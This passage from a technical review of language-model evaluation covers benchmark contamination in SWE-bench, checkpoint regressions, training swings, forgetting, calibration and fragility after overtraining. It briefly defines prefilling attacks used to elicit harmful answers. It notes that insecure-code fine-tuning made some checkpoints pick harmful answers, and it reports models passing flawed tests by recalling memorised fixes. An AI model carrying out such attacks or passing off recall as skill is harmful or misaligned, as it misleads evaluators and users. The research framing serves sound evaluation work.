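Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen the benchmark's tasks during training. The gap is much smaller for naming at least one file, which suggests that fixes in the other collections more often involve several files. If so, the first column exaggerates the difference. The models may also know the 12 projects unusually well. A programmer who has used Django for years can often guess which file contains a bug, and a model that has read thousands of pages about Django might do the same without having seen the fix. The results are a good reason to suspect that the models had seen the tasks, but they do not distinguish memory of the tasks from familiarity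 with the projects.

OpenAI had more direct evidence when it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the official solution and tried to get the models to reveal details of it. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a changed line of code and its position in the file. GPT-5's questions might have given away the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the cases that the company published.

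The benchmark also had faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it did not ask for. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated the error rate of the whole benchmark at 5 to 10 per cent, but these 82 tasks alone make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

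The flawed tests gave contaminated models a larger advantage. If a test requires a name that the task description does not give, a skilled programmer will probably fail, but a model that has memorised the official solution can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equal to 6 points on the benchmark. The tests for one of them, a Django task, required a parameter called "edit_only". In its reasoning, the model mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It could have learned that from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, which makes this contamination by a shared source. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming.

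OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised scores overall. *BenchChecker* (2026) flagged contaminated tasks and recalculated the results of the ten leading systems without them. Their scores fell by up to 11.8 per cent, which would take a system from 75 to about 66. The fall was more than 20 per cent on tasks that take a person one to four hours, but under 10 per cent on tasks that take less than an hour. This is consistent with models relying more on memory when a task is hard. However, the flagged tasks may also have been easier than others in the same group, in which case contamination explains only part of the fall.

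Some testers kept the benchmark but changed how they used it. *SWE Atlas* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened the tasks for signs of memorisation and left the suspicious ones out of its main results. If companies leave out different tasks, their scores are hard to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In its own tests, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the later fix. This stops a model from looking up the fix during the test, but the model may still remember it from training.

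OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning method found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. But the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked whether the required feature worked.

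The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1 per cent to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). This time the reason was the quality of the tasks, because programmers had written many of the original tests to check one particular change rather than to judge every valid solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

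## Abilities that disappear between checkpoints

Even on a benchmark free of contamination, a steady score can hide losses. Suppose two checkpoints each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | Later checkpoint right | Later checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint right | 700 | 100 |
| Earlier checkpoint wrong | 100 | 100 |

Two checkpoints can each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly even though the later one has gained 100 answers and lost 100. Researchers call a lost answer a regression or a "negative flip", and they calculate the rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers, divides the lost answers by all the questions, which gives 10 per cent here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the questions the older model got right, which gives 12.5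 per cent.

Average accuracy also leaves out most of what makes a model reliable. Consistency is whether the model succeeds again when a tester repeats or rewords a task. A model that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and one that solves every task eight times in ten both average 80 per cent. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. These qualities do not always improve together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that larger models were generally better calibrated and coped better with rewording, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent when tasks were repeated.

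The worst result on an important task can matter more than any average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. A model that improves from 80 to 85 per cent overall but falls from 99 to 90 per cent on drug doses has become worse for a hospital.

### Gained and lost answers in a real run

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) counts the answers Olmo 3 gained and lost during its main training stage. The table shows some results for the 32-billion-parameter model on 4,960 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 2,719 biomedical questions (BioASQ).

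| Test and part of the run | Accuracy | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 40% to 50% | 69.7 to 71.2 | 364 | 290 |
| TriviaQA, 90% to 100% | 76.8 to 77.7 | 255 | 212 |
| TriviaQA, 40% to 100% | 69.7 to 77.7 | 551 | 156 |
| BioASQ, 40% to 50% | 53.8 to 53.5 | 202 | 211 |

On BioASQ the average score barely moved, but the model lost about 14 per cent of its earlier correct answers. This fits a finding in *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to released models, that smaller overall improvements came with more lost answers. Many losses were temporary. Of the TriviaQA questions the model got right 40 per cent of the way through the run, it got 290 wrong at 50 per cent but 156 wrong at the end, so it recovered at least 134 of the 290.

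A model can stop answering a question correctly between checkpoints without losing any knowledge. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.36 and a wrong one 0.35, a tiny change can reverse their order. Guessing can also make answers change. Suppose a model reliably answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and guesses the rest at random. If two checkpoints guess independently, the later one will lose about 75 correct answers and gain about 75 with no change in knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore corrects its measures of forgetting for chance.

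Luck matters even more when a tester looks back over many checkpoints. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models solved between 6.4 and 56.1 per cent of benchmark questions at some point during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning but answered them wrongly at the end. If a model had a constant 20 per cent chance of solving a problem at each of eight checkpoints, there would be a 63 per cent chance that it solved the problem at least once but failed at the last checkpoint.

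Running each test case several times helps to separate real losses from chance. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, sorts test cases into those that pass consistently, those that fail occasionally and those that fail more than half the time. A case that moves from the first group to the last between checkpoints is much better evidence of a regression than a single answer that changes from right to wrong.

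Developers could save effort if they knew in advance which answers an update would lose. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in pairs of successive models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. On multiple-choice tests, the lost answers were mostly ones the older model had been unsure of, but on programming tasks the older model's confidence was a poor predictor of losses. No other signal worked for every task and pair of models, so a developer cannot safely retest only the answers that seemed likely to be lost.

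### The swings in Olmo 3

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026) found much larger losses on six kinds of test in which a shallow pattern or a first impression points to the wrong answer.

| Test | What comes before the question | Example question | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped | A favourable review | Positive | Negative |
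| Repeated answers | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truth and plausibility | Claims that are as true or false as they sound | Is Mercury's day longer than its year? | No | Yes |
| Intuitive answers | Nothing | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
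| Personas | About 90 minor facts about a person, such as the name of Hitler's dog | Who is your doctor? | None defined | Theo Morell |

On the successive-answers test with sums, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. These checkpoints are about 2,400 training steps apart. Training loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. In the Hitler version of the persona test, the model gave the right name about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions varied between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints.

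The model could probably still subtract. On the sums, the testers compared the probability of the right answer with that of the next number in the series, so a model that could not subtract and ignored the pattern would have scored near 50 per cent. A score of 0 means that the model gave a higher probability to the next number in the series every time. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 followed such patterns more often, and its score on one letter-counting test stayed near zero throughout training. Scores for both sizes of Apertus also swung.

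The swings also affected what checkpoints learned from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely.

### Possible explanations

Ordinary noise is a poor explanation for most of the swings. The scores are averages over four random seeds, most of the tests have hundreds of questions, and the models' results on ten common datasets were steady. The persona tests are weaker evidence because each has only five questions, asked 200 times, so if the answers to four change together, the score moves by 80 points.

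The choice of metric does not explain the swings either, since the difference between the two probabilities swung as well.

Training updates might also repeatedly overshoot, making the model's behaviour fluctuate. To test this, the researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step, using different batch sizes and learning rates, and found almost no change in its answers. A single update is therefore unlikely to cause the fluctuations, but small changes could still add up over 2,400 steps. The researchers also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints along the curve, which reduced the fluctuations but did not remove them.

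The researchers attribute the swings to competition between parts of the network for limited capacity. Parts that form early copy simple patterns, while others work out the answer, and the most recent training text may determine which prevail. To test this, the researchers continued training one checkpoint on three selections from Olmo 3's data. The score on the sums kept swinging when the selection was random. The model settled on copying the pattern when the text came from stretches of the original run that had favoured pattern-copying, and on the right answer when the text came from stretches that had favoured the right answer.

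This experiment is good evidence that the training text can steer the behaviour, but it does not show that limited capacity is the reason. Olmo 3's developers had shuffled the text, so one stretch of 20 billion tokens should be very similar to the next. The explanation therefore works only if the model is so close to a tipping point that small differences between stretches can change its behaviour.

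The tests are also small and artificial, and their results often disagree. Across checkpoints, the flipped-answer scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on sentiment and topic tests were almost uncorrelated. Scores on reworded versions of the same dataset agreed strongly. A checkpoint may therefore be misled by one pattern but not another, and a score of 0 on the sums does not show that it is generally bad.

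Developers who choose benchmarks for their smooth training curves may miss such losses. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the Ling 2.0 models, recommends monitoring pretraining only with benchmarks that are stable during training and rank models similarly before and after post-training. This rule could exclude a test like the one on sums.

### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* also used its tests to choose two checkpoints for post-training, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most of the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. Both then went through the same post-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent. After more general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint scored 53 per cent for resistance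 to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the later one scored 21 per cent.

The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training. Further training improved results on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data, but not on these two tests. This may explain why later checkpoints nearly always did better in *No Second Run*. Its fine-tuning data were broader, so its benchmarks probably tested less transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

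The result on prefilling attacks is more striking than the one on GPQA. GPQA's main set has only 448 questions, so the 6.5-point gap is about two standard errors at most. The researchers also chose the two checkpoints because they were extreme cases. A developer could reasonably try post-training a few earlier checkpoints as well as the last one, but this experiment does not show that six toy tests are enough to reliably pick the best one.

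### Forgotten facts

A model can also lose facts that it has only recently learned. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training data of OLMo checkpoints and tracked how quickly the benefit faded. It then estimated when the benefit would disappear completely. For repeated text inserted into a 7-billion-parameter model, the estimates were:

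| What the model had to do | Inserted after 170 billion tokens | Inserted after 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the original wording | 100 billion more tokens | 390 billion more tokens |
| Complete a reworded version | 70 billion | 210 billion |
| Combine several facts | 220 billion | 710 billion |

These are extrapolations, but they suggest that the model keeps new facts longer when it learns them later in training. If a fact appears again before the benefit has gone, the model can build on what remains. Frequent repetition does not prevent the fading, since even the passages that Wei and colleagues planted 256 times faded once the copies stopped.

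A model that no longer recalls a fact may still store it in its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment in which a model learned new facts in 20 rounds. For facts on which the model failed every test question, 225 of 327 wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. The model still answered about 77 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt supplied the fact, so the extra training had not destroyed its general ability to answer. The later facts may have interfered with recall of the earlier ones without erasing them. Such interference could explain why some of Olmo 3's lost trivia answers came back, but the facts may also have appeared again in its training data.

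### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Two training runs with the same recipe can reach the same score with different answers. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, the runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. To compare answers, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

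κ = (share of identical answers − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Kappa was about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models all began with similar wrong answers. It then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until the end of training. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option 62.5 per cent of the time. A developer who retrains a model from scratch may therefore get one with the same average score that makes different mistakes.

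The smaller models in this study also lost accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the largest kept improving. The pattern appeared in the typical run at each size, so a single unlucky seed doesn't explain it.

Runs that differ only in their random seed may end up more alike in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities and found that runs first became similar, then diverged sharply and later slowly converged again. This last convergence was faster in larger models and did not happen in smaller ones. Even at 3 billion parameters, small effects can depend on the seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the effect of synthetic pre-pretraining on a grammar score ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points over three seeds, while its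 effect on each of the main task categories had the same sign for all three.

### Does confidence follow knowledge?

Regressions would be easier to handle if a model became less confident whenever it lost the ability to answer a question correctly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary pretraining should produce calibrated confidence, because it trains the model to give accurate probabilities. The theory does not predict calibration after reinforcement learning. It predicts worse calibration when a model reasons at length, because the model may be unable to predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

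A checkpoint that is right 80 per cent of the time and has 80 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They defined confidence as the total probability the model gives to an answer across its various wordings. The later checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 0.903 on TriviaQA.

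That number is less impressive than it looks, because easy questions mostly stay easy from one checkpoint to the next. When they reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence for the later ones, the result was still 0.846. They then kept only the questions that one checkpoint got right and the other got wrong. On these, each checkpoint's own confidence scored 0.808, while the reused confidence scored 0.5, as it must when both checkpoints are given the same confidence for each question.

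Even the score of 0.808 is partly due to later checkpoints being right more often, since always assuming that the later checkpoint is right scores 0.712. When Wang and colleagues gave gains and losses equal weight, the checkpoint with the right answer was more confident about 68 per cent of the time. Confidence therefore follows changes in knowledge to some extent, but a developer relying on it would miss many regressions. They also used early checkpoints to train an add-on that estimates confidence. It scored only 0.688 on later checkpoints, so a developer who builds such a tool early in a run needs to check it again later.

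### Faults hidden in totals

Measurements inside the network can reveal problems that test scores miss. The model in *No Second Run*, 801-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. If one expert receives too many tokens, the others get little training. The team measured this imbalance with a number called MaxVio:

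MaxVio = (tokens sent to the busiest expert − average per expert) / average per expert

In the second of two pilot runs, the model-wide average imbalance looked normal while layers 15 and 18 were badly unbalanced. At 3 trillion tokens, layer 15 had an imbalance value above 14, meaning that its busiest expert received more than 15 times the average load. If two of the model's 48 layers had a value of 14 and the rest had values of 1, the average would be only about 1.5. In the first pilot, the values were so low in every layer that the team suspected its balancing penalty was stopping the experts from specialising.

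The team then weakened the penalty, lowered the learning rate and changed how the router was trained, among other things. In the main run, the imbalance in layer 15 was about 5 at 3 trillion tokens and rose sharply later, while benchmark gains slowed. The team thinks the rise and the slowdown may be connected and that the imbalance could serve as an early warning. The evidence is thin, because benchmark gains often slow late in training, and scores after brief fine-tuning kept rising during part of the same period.

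van der Wal and colleagues also found early signs of trouble inside their models. Two of their ten 410-million-parameter runs ended with unusually low scores after sudden jumps in loss. Statistics of the weights, such as their variance, had departed from those of the other runs long before the scores fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably, which is too late to save much computing power.

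Reading a model's free output can reveal faults that benchmarks and internal measurements would not show. During the 801-30B pilots, AI agents looked for odd patterns in the models' replies to greetings and everyday questions. One pilot model answered a request for a dinner recommendation with a quiz about whether a sentence made sense. When given the word "deepseek", it produced what looked like a secret access key, then repeated a configuration file over and over. The agents searched 1,053 subsets of the training data and traced the first fault to poorly filtered artificial questions and the second to uncleaned configuration files. The team then corrected the data.

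### What a regression suite should contain

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a developer runs on every checkpoint to see whether it can still do what earlier ones could. The suite should concentrate on tasks where failure would have serious consequences. To test drug-dose conversion, for example, it would need many problems that earlier checkpoints solved consistently, because a problem solved once by luck will cause false alarms. Each problem should appear in several wordings, and the model should attempt each wording several times.

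Some versions should contain a misleading pattern, such as a series of earlier problems with the same answer. The developer should test the plain version at the same checkpoint to find out whether the model has lost the ability or is only distracted by the pattern. A few very easy questions in the same format are also useful. If the model suddenly fails those, the cause may be formatting, as with the chat markers in the Olmo 3 trials.

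The report for each checkpoint should list gained and lost answers separately for each task and show the worst task, so that gains in poetry don't hide mistakes in medicine. It should also compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, particularly on the lost answers, and include internal measurements for each layer and a sample of free output. Checkpoints need to be close together, because the Olmo 3 collapse on sums began and ended within 40 billion tokens.

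The developer also needs to distinguish regressions from bad luck. Suppose the suite has 1,000 problems, and the model has a steady 95 per cent chance of solving each one. With 20 attempts per problem, the model will fail about 16 of the problems four or more times by chance alone. If the developer retests those problems with 20 new attempts each, the model will probably not fail any of them that often again, but it will keep failing a problem it can no longer solve.

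## When longer training makes a model more fragile

A checkpoint can pass every test in such a suite and still be a poor starting point for post-training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so does storing them at lower precision, which developers often do to make a model cheaper to run. In several experiments, models pretrained for longer lost more of their abilities from these changes.

### Lower loss, worse results after fine-tuning

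For a given amount of computing power, a model reaches the lowest loss with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more, which is called overtraining, because they are cheaper to use than large ones. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this can make later fine-tuning less effective. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter.

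The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning on example conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 per cent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent worse on ARC's science questions. The last 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining had brought roughly no gain to the fine-tuned model. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the name overstates a drop of 2 or 3 per cent.

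The effect also depended on the task. When fine-tuned to answer questions about images, the model scored higher on them the longer it had been pretrained, although it lost more of its other abilities. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in the models trained on more tokens. Up to a point, the benefit of extra training outweighed this damage, but beyond it, further training made the noisy models worse. With more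 noise, this point came earlier. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. A sharp model is the opposite of a tolerant one. For small changes:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × sharpness × (distance moved)²

If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in some direction and the sharpness in that direction is 10, the loss on general text rises by 0.05. With a sharpness of 40, the same move raises it by 0.2.

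The learning rate limits how sharp a model can become. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is ½ × s × w², where s is the sharpness. The slope is s × w, so a training step with learning rate r gives:

new w = w − r × s × w = (1 − r × s) × w

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weight jumps across the valley but ends up closer to the bottom. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and the weight moves further away each time. Training can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below 2 / r, which is 20 here. If the developer lowers the rate to 0.01, the limit rises to 200, and the model can settle into much narrower valleys. These often have a lower loss, which is why lowering the rate improves the base model.

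Real training uses random batches and adjusts the step size for each weight, so nobody has proved that language models follow this rule. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for evidence in the checkpoints of five open models. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model with a similar schedule, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the learning rate fell. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3's checkpoints, the loss of general abilities also rose sharply at that point.

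The timing is good evidence because the developers chose when to lower the learning rate. It is still only a correlation, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and developers often change the training data at that stage too.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the sharpness deliberately. They trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, in more than 80 pretraining runs followed by 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They trained some of the models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. This steers training away from weights where a small change would raise the loss a lot.

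Fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on code raised its general loss by about 0.5 with ordinary training and 0.1 with SAM, although both versions learned the code equally well. SAM's advantage remained when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same base loss, which suggests that SAM did not help only by slowing training down and leaving the model at an earlier, less fragile stage.

Sharpness probably explains only part of the damage. The formula above is an approximation that fails when fine-tuning moves the weights a long way. Springer and colleagues found that large changes did more harm than the formula predicts, while Watts and colleagues found that it usually overestimated the harm. The two groups tested different models and tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

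It is also unclear whether the number of tokens affects fragility independently of the learning rate. All the small models in the 2025 experiment ended with a learning rate of zero, and those trained for longer were more fragile. However, their rate fell gradually over the whole run, so a longer run also included more steps at a low rate.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can also test this. Developers usually train with 16 or 32 bits per weight and often reduce this to 4 afterwards. This shrinks the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits to 3.5, but each stored weight can then take only 16 values before rescaling. The rounding changes every weight slightly, much as adding noise does.

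Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, compressed hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the increase in held-out loss caused by compression grew early in training, stayed fairly constant for trillions of tokens, then grew sharply as the learning rate fell. OLMo 2 models of all four sizes showed a similar jump when their learning rate dropped steeply at the end of training.

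Earlier studies had concluded that compression harms a model more the longer it has been trained. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think those studies mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the amount of data. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and lowered the rate at various points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. Compression did about the same damage each time.

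Watts and colleagues found more damage with more tokens, even in 60-million-parameter models whose learning rate stayed constant until the last tenth of training. The length of training may therefore matter too, at least for very small models. But both studies found that the final drop in the learning rate matters a great deal, and that a higher peak rate earlier in training makes a model easier to compress.

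### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune with a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the fine-tuning examples. Models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubled how far the model's internal representations drifted, but less than doubled the reduction in fine-tuning loss. Large steps therefore cause more drift for the same amount of learning. However, lower rates require more steps, and if the rate is too low the model may not learn the new task well enough.

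A developer can also skip the final drop in the learning rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) tested a constant rate against six schedules that lowered it. The table compares the constant rate with the best of the six on each measure.

| Measure | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss of the base model | 0.071 worse | 0.127 worse |
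| Benchmark average of the base model | 1.7 points worse | 0.8 points worse |
| Benchmark average after fine-tuning | 0.3 points better | 1.1 points better |

Each of these gains is small enough to be noise. But when Yano and colleagues added a mid-training stage, the constant rate again came first at both sizes, by 0.8 and 1.1 points. In every comparison, a developer choosing by held-out loss would have picked a model that scored lower.

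SAM nearly doubles the computation per step. Watts and colleagues got much of the benefit by using it only while the learning rate was falling, which added about 10 per cent to the total computation. They then tried this during 50 billion tokens of mid-training on OLMo 2 1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The base model's average score was 42.9, against 43.2 with the ordinary method. After fine-tuning, it lost 31 per cent less of its general performance than the ordinary model with one set of mathematics data, 22 per cent less with another and 35 per cent less with instruction data. There was no improvement with a collection of texts about music, and Watts and colleagues do not know why. Compression to 4 bits did 40 per cent less damage to the SAM model than to the ordinary one.

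Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also helps with compression. In one experiment by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, averaged checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate performed worse at full precision than checkpoints trained with a lowered learning rate, but as well or better when compressed to 3 bits.

Another approach is to switch gradually from pretraining text to fine-tuning examples. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment this way, and longer pretraining did less harm. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also helped, but it meant processing the extra text.

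Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed data from later training stages into pretraining. In one experiment, a 135-million-parameter model saw some music texts during pretraining, then trained on music alone, and finally on chemistry. The early exposure made almost no difference to its loss on music before the chemistry stage, but afterwards the model retained more of what it had learned about music than it would have without that exposure. A test straight after the music stage would have missed this benefit. Feng and colleagues saw similar improvements with a 1-billion-parameter model.

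When the total amount of music text was fixed, using some of it early made the model worse at music at first but better at music after the chemistry training. Early mixing is therefore most useful if someone will fine-tune the model again. It may also raise the base model's scores but leave less room for later improvement.

### Loss of plasticity

A model can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because a model could keep everything it knows and still learn a new language more slowly than before.

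Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested this with models of 5 to 314 million parameters. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Practice with other languages helped the larger models at first, but all the models eventually became slower to learn. For a model with N parameters (not counting those that represent individual tokens), the decline began after approximately:

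training tokens = 65,000 × N^0.827

The formula predicts that the decline starts at 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model. This roughly agrees with the OLMo results, where the 1-billion-parameter model declined after about 2.5 trillion tokens and the larger models had not declined at 3 trillion. But a 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times the size of the largest model tested, and the changes in learning speed were often only about 1 per cent.

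Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw a decline in the three smallest models they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause. Many of the models had more inactive units and larger weights, but neither consistently matched the decline. A falling learning rate was not the cause, since they kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. Avoiding the final drop in the learning rate may therefore make a model less fragile without preserving its ability to learn quickly.

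### Small models or poor settings?

The original result may apply only to small models. The lack of a decline at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence for this, because those models were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B declined after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. The benefit of a constant learning rate was also larger at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and damage from compression jumped even at 32 billion.

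Long training does not always harm a small model, however. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 1B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, was highly competitive with similar models after post-training. Its developers had trouble getting gains from more tokens and suspected that the model was too small to make good use of them. They did not report results for an earlier checkpoint given the same post-training, so the model could have been competitive but still worse than it would have been with less training.

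A more serious objection is that poor fine-tuning settings may explain the damage. Springer and colleagues chose the best of seven learning rates for each OLMo-1B checkpoint, but judged them only by AlpacaEval. A lower rate would probably have preserved more general ability. In their small models, though, longer pretraining eventually worsened results on two of the fine-tuning tasks, even at the best rate for each checkpoint. Yano and colleagues tried a wide range of fine-tuning rates for every model and still found that lowering the learning rate during pretraining led to worse performance after fine-tuning.

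The evidence that lowering the learning rate makes models more fragile, including models with several billion parameters, is therefore fairly strong. There is much less evidence that extra tokens make a large model worse after careful fine-tuning. Longer pretraining kept improving the fine-tuned versions of 801-30B-A3B, but the learning rate was constant during the stretches tested.

### Plotting what a checkpoint learns and loses

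A developer can check for this problem by fine-tuning several checkpoints, including some from before and after the pretraining learning rate falls. Every checkpoint should get the same examples, number of steps and range of fine-tuning learning rates, with a few random seeds for each. The developer then measures loss on held-out fine-tuning examples, to see what the model learned, and on held-out pretraining text, to see what it lost.

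A single fine-tuning rate can be misleading, because one checkpoint may look less damaged only because it learned less. The developer should therefore plot the two losses against each other and compare checkpoints that learned the task equally well. Suppose the best results are:

| Loss on the new task | General loss: earlier checkpoint | General loss: later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.50 | 2.40 |
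| 1.3 | 2.52 | 2.44 |
| 1.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| 1.0 | 2.70 | 2.90 |

The later checkpoint always loses more, but it is still the better choice if a task loss of 1.3 is good enough. If the task requires a loss of 1.0, the earlier checkpoint is better.

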